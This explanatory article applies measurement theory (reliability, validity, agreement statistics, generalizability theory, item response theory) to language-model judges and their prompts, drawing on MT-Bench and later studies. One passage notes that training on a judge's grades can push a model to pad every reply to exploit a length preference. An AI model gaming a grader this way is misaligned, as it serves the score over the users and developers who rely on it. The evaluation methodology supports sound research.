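# Validating LLM judges and their prompts as measuring instruments

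## The judge and its prompt as one measuring instrument

A language model judge is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) that reads another model's output and returns a grade, a label or a preference. Developers use judges because much of what they want to know about a model can't be checked against an answer key. No simple program can check whether an essay is clear, or whether a reply to a dangerous request gives real help, and the people who could check are slow and expensive. A judge can grade thousands of answers in an hour. Researchers treat these grades as measurements, so they need to find out whether the grades measure what people take them to measure. Designers of school exams and personality tests have worked on the same problem for most of a century.

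Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and made the first systematic study of it, though they credit their own earlier blog post and several other groups with trying it before. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six chatbots. They then compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, most of them graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed with each other (81% to 82%). In the same month the paper appeared, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a public ranking of chatbots, listed MT-Bench scores assigned by GPT-4 beside ratings based on 42,000 human votes.

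That 85% agreement depends on how ties are treated as well as on GPT-4. With the same judge and prompt, agreement was 66% when Zheng and colleagues included ties and counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it flipped after the two answers swapped places.

### One verdict, from item to score

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two chatbots, X and Y, answers history questions more accurately. Each item consists of one question and both chatbots' answers. The researcher adds instructions ("decide which answer is more accurate") and a rubric with the grading criteria (correct names and dates, no invented sources, no credit for length). All of this text, including the item, is the prompt. The researcher sends it to a specific version of the judge model with specific sampling settings, which control how random its reply is.

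Changing the prompt can greatly change a judge's error rate, even when the model stays the same. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as right. With the default prompt, it did so in 14 of 20 cases. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, the count fell to 6. When the prompt also included a solution GPT-4 had worked out separately beforehand, the count was 3. Twenty cases is a small sample, but a drop from 70% to 15% is hard to attribute to chance.

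A judge returns raw text, often a paragraph of reasoning followed by a verdict. A parser, usually a few lines of code, extracts the verdict and discards the rest. If the judge wrote that both answers have merit or left out the required format, the parser may find no verdict, and a fallback rule has to supply one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. If the parser could not read a first-round reply, the code recorded a vote for answer A. Final verdicts were up to 31.7 percentage points more accurate than first-round verdicts, but the logs contained neither the raw replies nor a record of parsing failures. The paper therefore does not attribute the gain to the debate. Some of it may come from the judges persuading each other, and some may come from the parser's default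 having less effect after the first round.

The tie rule addresses position bias, the tendency of judges to favour an answer for its place in the prompt. Careful researchers therefore ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. Zheng and colleagues declared a winner only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. They mention a looser alternative, assigning positions at random so that the bias averages out over many items.

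The researcher may also sample several verdicts per item and take a majority vote, but the gain can be small. Yang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, because the model mostly made the same mistakes each time.

Finally, the researcher turns the verdicts into a score. Suppose X wins 50 of 100 items, Y wins 30, and 20 are ties. X's win rate is 62.5% if the researcher drops the ties, 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and 50% if only outright wins count. All three are defensible, and a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell how the ties were handled.

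The *prompting protocol* is everything in this chain except the item and the judge model: the instructions, rubric, scale, order of answers, sampling settings, parser, tie rule and vote. A *judging instrument* is one version of one judge model combined with one prompting protocol. Validation should test this combination, because it produces the score.

### Grading one answer, comparing two

The history example used pairwise comparison. The main alternative is to show the judge one answer and ask for a grade, such as 1 to 10, or a label, such as pass or fail. Either form can include a reference answer. Some protocols instead ask the judge to rank a list of answers.

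In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 6 models make 15 pairs and 30 models make 435. Single grading avoids that growth, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute grades probably shift more than preferences do when someone replaces the judge. The choice of method also changes the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's single grades into preferences and compared them with GPT-4's own pairwise verdicts. The two agreed at least 95% of the time when ties were left out and 70% of the time when ties were counted, which is not much better than GPT-4's agreement with people.

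People use the verdicts for three main purposes. The first is ranking models, as on the LMSYS leaderboard. The second is training, where a developer uses the judge's grades as a reward to adjust the model so that it earns higher ones. *FairJudge* (2026) describes this kind of preference-based alignment, together with evaluation, as the practical purpose of judges. The third is measuring safety behaviour, where a judge might, for instance, read a model's replies to harmful requests and label each one as a refusal or as help.

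### Construct, reliability and validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the example of measuring a person's height to introduce the vocabulary. The *construct* is the property one wants to measure, in this case the distance from the soles of the feet to the top of the head when a person stands straight. *Reliability* is how far the readings stay the same when someone repeats the measurement under conditions that should not matter. If an adult's readings change by several inches from one day to the next, the procedure is unreliable, perhaps because the person wore different shoes. *Validity* is how far evidence supports reading the number as a measure of the construct, for a stated use. A person who wears the same thick boots every time gets reliable readings that are all too large.

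Jacobs and Wallach write each reading of a person's height as $\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$, the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches $h$. If the person wears boots of height $b$ for every reading, the average approaches $h + b$ instead, and taking more readings won't reveal the difference. Similarly, a majority vote can remove the random part of a judge's error but not the systematic part.

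A judge's verdicts can be influenced by something other than what it is meant to measure, such as length. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and pasted the reworded copy in front of the original, which made the answer longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 were highly consistent, but they were wrong if the construct was quality. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls this kind of contamination construct-irrelevant variance. Its opposite is construct underrepresentation, where the measure leaves out part of what it should cover, like a "helpfulness" judge that scores only tone.

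The phrase "for a stated use" matters because the same error can be harmless in one use and serious in another. Height measured in shoes is the wrong number for a medical chart but may well be the right one for designing a doorway. Similarly, if a lenient judge passes an extra 5% of replies from every model, the models' ranking stays the same, but the rate of harmful replies in a safety report will be wrong. Training can amplify a judge's errors because it pushes the model towards whatever earns a high grade, so a small, irrelevant preference for length can produce a model that pads every reply.

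Test theorists reached this view through personality testing, where they had no trusted measure to compare a test with. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed judging a test by a network of predictions about the trait it is supposed to measure. They wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick extended validity to include the actions people take based on a score and the consequences of those actions. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as an argument in which the tester lays out each step from the score to the decision, then looks for evidence on the doubtful steps. The professional standards for testing in the United States now define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores for proposed uses. Shepard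 (2016) defends this definition because it makes interpretation and use one idea.

Some theorists still object and place validity in the instrument itself. The dispute has limited consequences for LLM judges, because on either view a new prompt creates something new to check. Cronbach wrote in 1971 that what one validates is "an interpretation of data arising from a specified procedure" (quoted in Shepard, 1993, *Evaluating Test Validity*). That procedure includes the conditions under which people take the test, which for a judge correspond to the prompting protocol.

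Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to machine learning in their work on fairness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies them to LLM judges. It finds that researchers have mostly tested judges' reliability, such as consistency across repeated runs or small changes of wording, and have left validity underexplored. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes the same criticism of AI evaluation in general.

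Chehbouni and colleagues give an example of how loosely researchers can handle a construct. Many studies check judges against SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The human raters saw five summaries side by side and rated the fluency of each from 1 to 5, following a written definition. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested judges against those ratings. One replaced the definition with its own and used a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the definition but told the judge that one star meant "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third gave no definition. All three reported on "fluency" and compared their judge with the same human ratings.

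### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Most validation of judges starts by comparing their verdicts with *gold labels*, reference verdicts that usually come from people. The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the gold label. Here is an invented result for 100 items.

| | Human: pass | Human: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 80 | 10 | 90 |
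| Judge: fail | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two agree on 80 + 5 = 85 items, so observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.85. This is no better than a judge that passed every item without reading it, which would also agree with this human on 85 items.

The trouble is that two raters who both say "pass" most of the time will often coincide by accident. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a statistics page at the University of York, has an example of two observers who agree on 68% of cases although their ratings are entirely independent of each other. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. It first works out the agreement $p_e$ that the raters' label frequencies would produce by chance. In the table the judge passes 90% and the human 85%, so they would coincide on "pass" with probability 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 and on "fail" with probability 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, which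 makes $p_e$ = 0.78. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.78}{1 - 0.78} \approx 0.32.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. The judge that passes everything gets 0. If the judge and the human had each passed half the items, $p_e$ would be 0.50 and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

Only a better judge would reach 85% on balanced items, though. The judge in the table catches only 5 of the 15 items that the human failed. With the same error rates on a set with equal numbers of passes and fails, it would agree with the human about 64% of the time. Percent agreement depends as much on the mix of items as on the judge. Kappa is better, but it also changes with the mix.

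Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed within items and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if one paired up all the labels at random, ignoring which item they came from. In the table $D_o$ is 0.15. The 200 labels comprise 175 passes and 25 fails, and a random pair of them differs with probability 0.22, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.22, or about 0.32 again. Alpha earns its keep in messier data. It takes any number of raters, tolerates missing labels, and on a numerical scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

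The two MT-Bench agreement rates are similar once chance agreement is subtracted. Two judges picking at random would agree 33% of the time with ties allowed and 50% without, so the rates of 66% and 85% are 33 and 35 points above chance.

Neither kappa nor alpha shows why two raters agree. Shepard's 1993 review retells a story about workers who took a packing test for an assembly line. Arm length correlated with packing speed, but only because the testers happened to seat people at a certain distance from the materials. A shared rubric or a parser default can similarly create agreement between a judge and the labels it has to match.

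The gold labels may also be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Disagreement can mislead too, because a judge could in principle become more accurate than its human labels, as thermometers became more accurate than touch. People first trusted thermometers partly because the readings matched their sense of hot and cold, but nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. That change took other evidence, such as steady melting points and a theory of heat, so a low kappa alone cannot show that the judge is right and the labels are wrong.

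### Why separate tests of judge and prompt can fail

Choosing the best judge and the best prompt separately saves effort, but may not give the best pair. Here are invented accuracies against gold labels for two judges and two prompts, which we treat as exact.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 85% | 75% |
| Judge B | 75% | 85% |

One team compares the judges using prompt 1 and finds A ahead by 10 points. Another team compares the prompts using judge B and finds prompt 2 ahead by 10 points. Both results are correct. A developer who reads both reports picks judge A and prompt 2, and might expect the two gains to raise accuracy from 75%, the score for judge B with prompt 1, to 95%. But nobody has tested judge A with prompt 2, and that combination is 75% accurate.

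Each judge averages 80% across the prompts and each prompt averages 80% across the judges, so the averages give no reason to prefer one judge or one prompt over another. The results differ only by which judge is paired with which prompt.

Real studies often vary one thing at a time. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, compares judges from earlier papers, then tests different models using the prompt from one of them, the Arena-Hard Judge. This is safer than the mix-and-match above because the study ran every combination it ranks. But it ranks the models only under the Arena-Hard prompt, and another prompt could change the order. In the invented table, a study that used only prompt 1 would rank A first, while one that used only prompt 2 would rank B first.

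Data from 2023 already showed that a prompt edit's effect on one judge can be a poor guide to its effect on another. Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers to each question, swapped the order, and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same. Changing the names that the prompt gave to the two assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency from 23.8% to 56.2%, but GPT-4's only from 65.0% to 66.2%. An engineer who tuned the prompt on GPT-4 would have seen little reason to rename the assistants. These results don't establish which combination of judge and prompt was more valid, because consistency is not accuracy and near-identical answers make for a hard test.

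Cronbach and Meehl hold that a new way of scoring an old test needs validation on fresh data, just as a new test does. Zheng and colleagues, who studied helpfulness and largely left safety aside, expected that similar methods could measure honesty and harmlessness if the default prompt were modified. They may be right, but the modified prompt makes a new instrument with a new construct, so the 85% agreement figure does not carry over to it.

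Taken literally, the rule is unworkable, because teams edit prompts every week, companies retire models, and nobody will collect new human labels for every tiny edit. Cronbach and Meehl allow some generalization from past results when they discuss a questionnaire that scores people's interest in many different occupations. If one scale predicts careers well, that is little evidence that the others do, but if thirty scales had all done so, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first. By the same reasoning, a team that has run its judge with many prompts of the kind it expects to use, and found that accuracy held steady, has some grounds to trust the next one. A good result with only one prompt doesn't provide those grounds. How many prompts and judges a team has to try depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from the judge, the prompt and the pairing of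 the two, all of which the team can estimate.

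## What measurement theory can attribute to the judge and to the prompt

When several teachers mark essays on several topics, a student's mark depends partly on which teacher and topic the student happened to get. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much of the variation in such marks comes from each source. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) defines a *facet* as a set of similar conditions of measurement. In a writing test, the essay topics are one facet and the raters are another. For an LLM judge, the main facets are the judge model, the prompt and the repeated call, and the answer being evaluated corresponds to the student.

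Testers who know how much error each source contributes can work out where extra effort would most improve reliability. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) analyses a California science test in which three raters scored each student on five tasks. The raters ranked the students almost identically, but the ranking changed a lot from task to task. Switching to ten tasks and one rater would cut the ratings per student from 15 to 10 and raise the reliability coefficient from 0.70 to 0.80.

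### A score as a sum of effects

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies the theory to language models that grade learners' English. In slightly different notation, the score that judge $j$ gives answer $a$ under prompt $p$ on call $c$ is

$$X_{ajpc} = \mu + A_a + J_j + P_p + (JP)_{jp} + (AJ)_{aj} + (AP)_{ap} + (AJP)_{ajp} + \epsilon_{ajpc}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. $A_a$ is the answer's average score, taken over every judge and prompt the researcher would accept, minus that mean. $J_j$ and $P_p$ are the general leniency of the judge and of the prompt, and $(JP)_{jp}$ is the extra leniency of one particular pairing. $(AJ)_{aj}$ is a judge's extra leniency toward one particular answer, perhaps because the answer uses bullet points and this judge gives such answers higher scores. $(AP)_{ap}$ is the same for a prompt, $(AJP)_{ajp}$ is the same for a pairing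 of judge and prompt, and $\epsilon$ is the variation from one call to the next. In the invented two-by-two table of accuracies above, the two judges had equal averages and so did the two prompts, so the pairing accounted for all the variation.

The prompts have to be rewordings of one rubric. If one of them adds a criterion, it measures something else, and the change in scores is no longer measurement error.

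The model treats the effects as uncorrelated, so their variances add up. A researcher estimates the variances in a *G study*, typically by having every judge grade every answer with every prompt several times. A *D study* then uses the estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with $n_J$ judges, $n_P$ prompts and $n_C$ calls for each pairing. The prediction depends on which errors matter. Relative error includes only the terms that can change the order of the answers:

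$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{AJ}}{n_J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{AP}}{n_P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{AJP}}{n_J n_P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\epsilon}}{n_J n_P n_C}.$$

Absolute error also includes the terms that move all the scores up or down together:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{abs}} = \sigma^2_{\text{rel}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{J}}{n_J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{P}}{n_P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{JP}}{n_J n_P}.$$

Each error has its own coefficient, which is the share of variance that comes from the answers:

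$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_A}{\sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_{\text{rel}}}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_A}{\sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_{\text{abs}}}.$$

The generalizability coefficient, $E\rho^2$, is the relative form and suits a researcher who only wants to rank answers. The dependability coefficient, $\Phi$, is the absolute form. It suits a team that applies a pass mark or compares scores from different prompts, because a lenient prompt distorts those results.

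### One prompt compared with three

Here are invented variances for a judge that grades on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Answer | 4.0 |
| Judge | 0.3 |
| Prompt | 0.6 |
| Judge × prompt | 0.3 |
| Answer × judge | 0.6 |
| Answer × prompt | 0.9 |
| Answer × judge × prompt | 0.6 |
| Repeated call | 0.3 |

With one judge, one prompt and one call, relative error is 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.4. Absolute error adds 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3, for a total of 3.6. With three prompts, every term that involves the prompt or the call shrinks to a third of its size.

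| Design | Relative error | Absolute error | $E\rho^2$ | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one call | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| One prompt, three calls | 2.2 | 3.4 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Three prompts, one call each | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Averaging three prompts halves both errors. Calling the judge three times with the same prompt barely reduces the errors, because the leniency and preferences that the prompt introduces are the same every time. Adding prompts also has a limit, because the judge's own leniency and preferences remain in every score. With a single judge, $\Phi$ can't exceed 4.0/4.9, or about 0.82.

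These calculations treat the judge as one draw from a larger set of acceptable judges. A team that will only use this judge may prefer to treat it as fixed. The judge's particular preferences then count as part of what the team is measuring, and $E\rho^2$ for one prompt rises from 0.63 to 4.6/6.4, or 0.72. The scores haven't changed, but the team is making a narrower claim, about how this judge rates the answers and not about how acceptable judges in general would rate them. Brennan (2000) warns that investigators sometimes fix a facet in this way without noticing.

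### One judge with one prompt

If a team has only one judge and one prompt, the model collapses. The terms that are the same for every answer merge into one constant, and the terms that belong to a given answer merge into one number per answer:

$$X_{ac} = (\mu + J + P + JP) + (A_a + AJ_a + AP_a + AJP_a) + \epsilon_{ac}.$$

A lenient judge with a strict prompt can produce the same scores as a strict judge with a lenient prompt. No statistical technique can separate the judge's severity from the prompt's, because these data contain only the sum of the two.

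Repeated calls do separate out $\epsilon$, and many teams check reliability this way. With the invented variances, the merged answer term has variance 4.0 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 6.1, so the reliability across repeated calls is 6.1/6.4, or 0.95. When judges and prompts count as sources of error, the same scores have an $E\rho^2$ of 0.63 and a $\Phi$ of 0.53. Kishore finds a similar gap in a simulation with three models and four prompts, where repeated runs of one configuration have a typical Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, but $E\rho^2$ is 0.74 and $\Phi$ is 0.67.

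By testing several prompts with one judge, the team can estimate how much that judge's scores depend on the wording. But it can't separate the judge's particular preferences from the quality of the answers, or a prompt's general effect from its effect on this judge. Separating all of these requires several judges and several prompts.

Measuring the prompt's effect also takes repeated calls, because two prompts will produce somewhat different verdicts by chance even if the wording has no effect. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a control in which the supposedly different prompts were identical, so the true prompt variation was zero. With two calls in each condition, the ordinary estimate of that variation for a Qwen judge was 0.041. A correction that compares only distinct calls brought it to −0.005.

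The correction matters when the sampling temperature is set to zero, a popular way to make the judge give the same verdict on every call. When Feng and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-27B, variation between calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but variation between prompts rose from 0.011 to 0.054. One mechanism is that a judge at temperature zero always picks the likelier verdict. If it previously picked answer A 60% of the time under one prompt and 40% under another, it now picks A every time under the first and never under the second, so its verdicts are perfectly repeatable but depend on the prompt.

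Studies that vary both judge and prompt find that the sources of variance differ greatly in size. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges label 141 chatbot replies from a safety benchmark, AILuminate, under five wordings of the instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score, and judges' disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%, but the pairing of prompt and judge accounted for 12.4%. Rewording the instructions made different judges stricter or more lenient by different amounts, and these shifts mostly cancelled out when averaged across judges.

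The variance shares won't carry over to other tasks. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which crossed language models with three families of prompts, reports that prompts contributed little, even counting their interactions with the model. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) estimates such components for essay scoring. Estimates from only a few judges or prompts are also very imprecise. In Kishore's simulation, the 95% interval for variance in leniency across three models ran from 0.02 to 4.1. Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases of the prompt, which are easy to write, but new judges are harder to find.

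Even a perfect G study can't detect an error that all the judges and prompts share. Kishore built one into the simulated data by making every model reward longer answers more than the human raters did. This raised the variance between answers, which the formulas treat as signal, and so inflated the coefficients. The bias showed up only when Kishore compared the scores with human ratings. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) accept the same limit for panels of judges. They measure each judge's bias as a distance from the panel's average, so any bias the whole panel shares cancels out.

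### Three statistics that need no labels and no second prompt

Classical test theory offers statistics that a team can compute from verdicts it already has, without the many calls of a crossed study or the human effort of gold labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three of these statistics and finds that none measures the judge. This Zhu is not the lead author of *CyclicJudge*.

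Zhu wrote 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that an answer might make, and constructed 210 short answers by including a random subset of the claims. Zhu replaced most of the missing claims with distractors, which are sentences on the same subtopic that assert something else. The correct verdict on every claim was therefore known without human labels. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then judged whether each claim was present.

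The parser could read the judge's output for only 180 of the 210 answers. On those, the judge got 85 of 1,800 verdicts wrong (4.72%). In almost all the errors, the judge credited a claim the answer didn't make. It credited 10.4% of the claims that were absent and missed only 0.1% of those that were present. For instance, it credited an answer about refrigerators with a claim about an expansion valve, which the answer never mentioned. Counting all the verdicts for the 30 unreadable outputs as errors would raise the error rate to 18.3%.

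**KR-20.** The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, from 1937, measures whether the parts of a test go together. For $K$ yes-or-no elements it is

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers that satisfy element $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. If answers that satisfy one element tend to satisfy the others, the totals spread out and the coefficient rises. On the judge's verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223. On the gold labels, which contain no errors at all, it was 0.5231. A reader who took 0.52 as a poor mark for the judge would have to give a perfect judge the same mark.

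The formula has terms for answers and elements but none for the scorer, so scattered errors by the judge lower the result, while errors that cluster within an answer can raise it by making the elements look more alike. Zhu calculated that scattered errors at the judge's actual rates would have given about 0.47, and the clustering brought the value back up to 0.52. The near-match with the gold labels is therefore partly luck. With only 13 questions left after the parsing failures, the data are also compatible with a difference of about 0.07 in either direction.

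The make-up of the answer bank has a much larger effect. Zhu simulated judges with the same 4.72% error rate on banks that differed only in how much the answers varied in quality. When every answer had the same chance of containing each claim, KR-20 averaged 0.01. When the chance ranged from 10% in some answers to 90% in others, it averaged 0.68. This effect has long been known in testing as range restriction. If the answers are all about equally good, differences in their total scores are mostly noise, however accurate the scorer. A wider bank can also give a less accurate judge a similar KR-20, which was 0.45 for a judge with 10% errors on one bank and 0.46 for a judge with 20% errors on a wider one.

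**The dependability index.** Teams often use a judge to pass or fail answers, for example by requiring an answer to satisfy five of the ten elements. The index $\Phi(\lambda)$ adapts the dependability coefficient to a pass mark $\lambda$. It is the squared distance of the true scores from the pass mark, divided by the squared distance of the observed scores from it. Although the index runs from 0 to 1, it is not the probability of a correct decision.

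Suppose an answer deserves 0.8, the pass mark is 0.5, and the answer receives 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability. Every decision is correct, because both scores pass. But the true squared distance from the pass mark is 0.09 and the average observed one is (0.04 + 0.16)/2 = 0.10, so the index for this answer is 0.09/0.10 = 0.9.

**Livingston–Lewis accuracy** estimates the probability of a correct decision, where "correct" means that the pass or fail result matches the one a larger set of elements would give. The method treats the ten checklist elements as a sample from all those the checklist might have used. This suits a school exam board, whose questions are a sample of the syllabus, but someone auditing a judge wants to know whether it was right about the ten elements it was given.

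Zhu calculated both statistics from the judge's verdicts and again from the gold labels.

| Pass mark | Judge's actual accuracy | $\Phi(\lambda)$, judge | $\Phi(\lambda)$, gold | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

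These statistics don't measure the scorer's accuracy. If they did, every value in the gold columns would be 1.00, because the gold labels contain no errors. At pass marks of four and five, the judge even gets higher values than the gold labels.

Zhu recommends making this comparison for any reliability statistic, by also computing it on the gold labels to see what an error-free scorer would get. A team with gold labels can evaluate the judge by measuring its accuracy, without a reliability statistic, and Zhu also wants teams to report the judge's error rates. The comparison is most useful for interpreting a coefficient that someone has already reported. But matching the gold value proves little, because a judge with clustered errors can match it by accident, as happened here with KR-20.

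Zhu's experiment used one judge on a task close to spotting sentences, so the 4.72% error rate is weak evidence about other judges or other tasks. The main argument follows from the formulas and doesn't depend on that rate. The formulas would have no term for the judge even if it made many more errors.

### Prompt variants as test items

Item response theory models each individual response. On a school test, the probability that a student gets a question right depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and the analyst estimates both from the results. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies this to judges. The answers being judged replace the students, their quality replaces ability, and variants of the judge's prompt replace the questions.

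They use the graded response model, which handles ratings on a scale. The probability that answer $a$ gets a score of at least $k$ under prompt variant $p$ is

$$P(Y_{pa} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_a - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

The answer's quality, $\theta_a$, is the same for all the variants. The threshold, $\beta_{pk}$, is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring at least $k$. The discrimination, $\alpha_p$, is how sharply that chance rises with quality around the threshold. If the discrimination is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 1.0, an answer of quality 1.0 has a 50% chance of scoring at least 4. If a stricter variant raises the threshold to 1.5, the same answer's chance falls to 27%.

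For each of seven judge models, Choi and colleagues fitted the model to scores from four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They derived two main statistics. The first compares the variants. Among answers that got the same score, it measures how widely estimated quality varies, and then how much that spread differs between prompts. A difference under 10% counts as acceptable. The second is marginal reliability,

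$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta) + \overline{\sigma^2}},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the estimated quality of an answer and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average uncertainty of those estimates. They treat values above 0.7 as acceptable and write that a model with low $\rho$ "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

Choi and colleagues vary the prompt, so their approach, unlike KR-20, gives information about how a judge responds to wording, at least for small edits. Zhu objects to the fixed threshold. The numerator of $\rho$ is the variance of the answers' quality, so $\rho$ is open to range restriction in the same way. As an invented example, if quality has a variance of 0.9 and error has a variance of 0.3, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the judge passes. If the same judge, with the same error variance, scores a set of more similar answers whose quality has a variance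 of 0.5, $\rho$ drops to 0.63. The fitted model fixes the scale of quality in advance, so a narrower set would appear as greater uncertainty instead of lower quality variance, but $\rho$ would still fall.

The results in Choi and colleagues' paper support the objection. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether chatbot dialogue was understandable. All seven may be unable to tell, but the two-point scale and a shortage of unintelligible dialogue seem likelier causes. GPT-4o had a $\rho$ of 0.57 when rating naturalness on a three-point scale. A more detailed prompt raised it to 0.83, and a five-point scale raised it to 0.95. The model was the same throughout, so the 0.57 cannot have been its limit and applies only to GPT-4o with that protocol and set of dialogues.

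A high $\rho$ does not prove that a judge measures quality either. The model infers $\theta$ from the judge's own scores, so $\theta$ represents quality only as that judge rates it, and a judge that reliably scored length would also have a high $\rho$. When the judges rated images, $\rho$ ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, but the correlation between their ratings and human ratings was close to zero. For this reason, Choi and colleagues compare judges with people in a separate second step.

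Comparing $\rho$ between judges is safer than applying a cut-off if they all score the same answers. Zhu makes this point about Feuer and colleagues, who used Cronbach's alpha, a relative of KR-20, to compare four judges on one benchmark. The answers can't explain a difference in alpha between those judges, although clustered errors can still give a worse judge a higher value. Other item response models can represent the judge itself. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, which includes a term for each rater's severity, but estimating that term requires several raters.

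### Which questions need labels and which need more prompts

The older statistics are still useful. KR-20 is a sensible way for a benchmark designer to check whether a checklist ranks answers consistently. A low value needn't be a fault, since a checklist of unrelated facts will have one even if every fact matters. Livingston–Lewis accuracy shows whether a checklist is long enough. On Zhu's error-free labels it was 0.78 at a pass mark of five, so the particular choice of ten claims would put roughly one answer in five on the wrong side of the mark. This can be fixed by lengthening the checklist but not by improving the judge.

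The table adapts Zhu's guide to which evidence answers which question, with a row added for the choice of judge.

| Question | What answers it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the judge's pass or fail correct? | Accuracy against gold labels | Gold labels |
| Which criteria does it get wrong, and in which direction? | Error rates for each criterion | Gold labels |
| How much do its scores depend on the wording of the prompt? | Prompt variance components | Several prompts |
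| Would another judge give similar scores? | Judge variance components | Several judges |
| Do the checklist elements rank answers consistently? | KR-20 | Neither labels nor more prompts |
| Would a pass survive a different choice of elements? | Livingston–Lewis accuracy | Neither labels nor more prompts |

To test the effect of prompt wording, Zhu proposes giving one judge the same answers and checklist under three paraphrases of the instructions. In simulation, this works on average even for a judge that never changes its verdict under a fixed prompt, for which repeated calls would show perfect reliability. But three paraphrases are too few for a single study to rely on. The average $\Phi$ across the simulated studies was about 0.87, but most individual studies gave values between 0.67 and 0.99.

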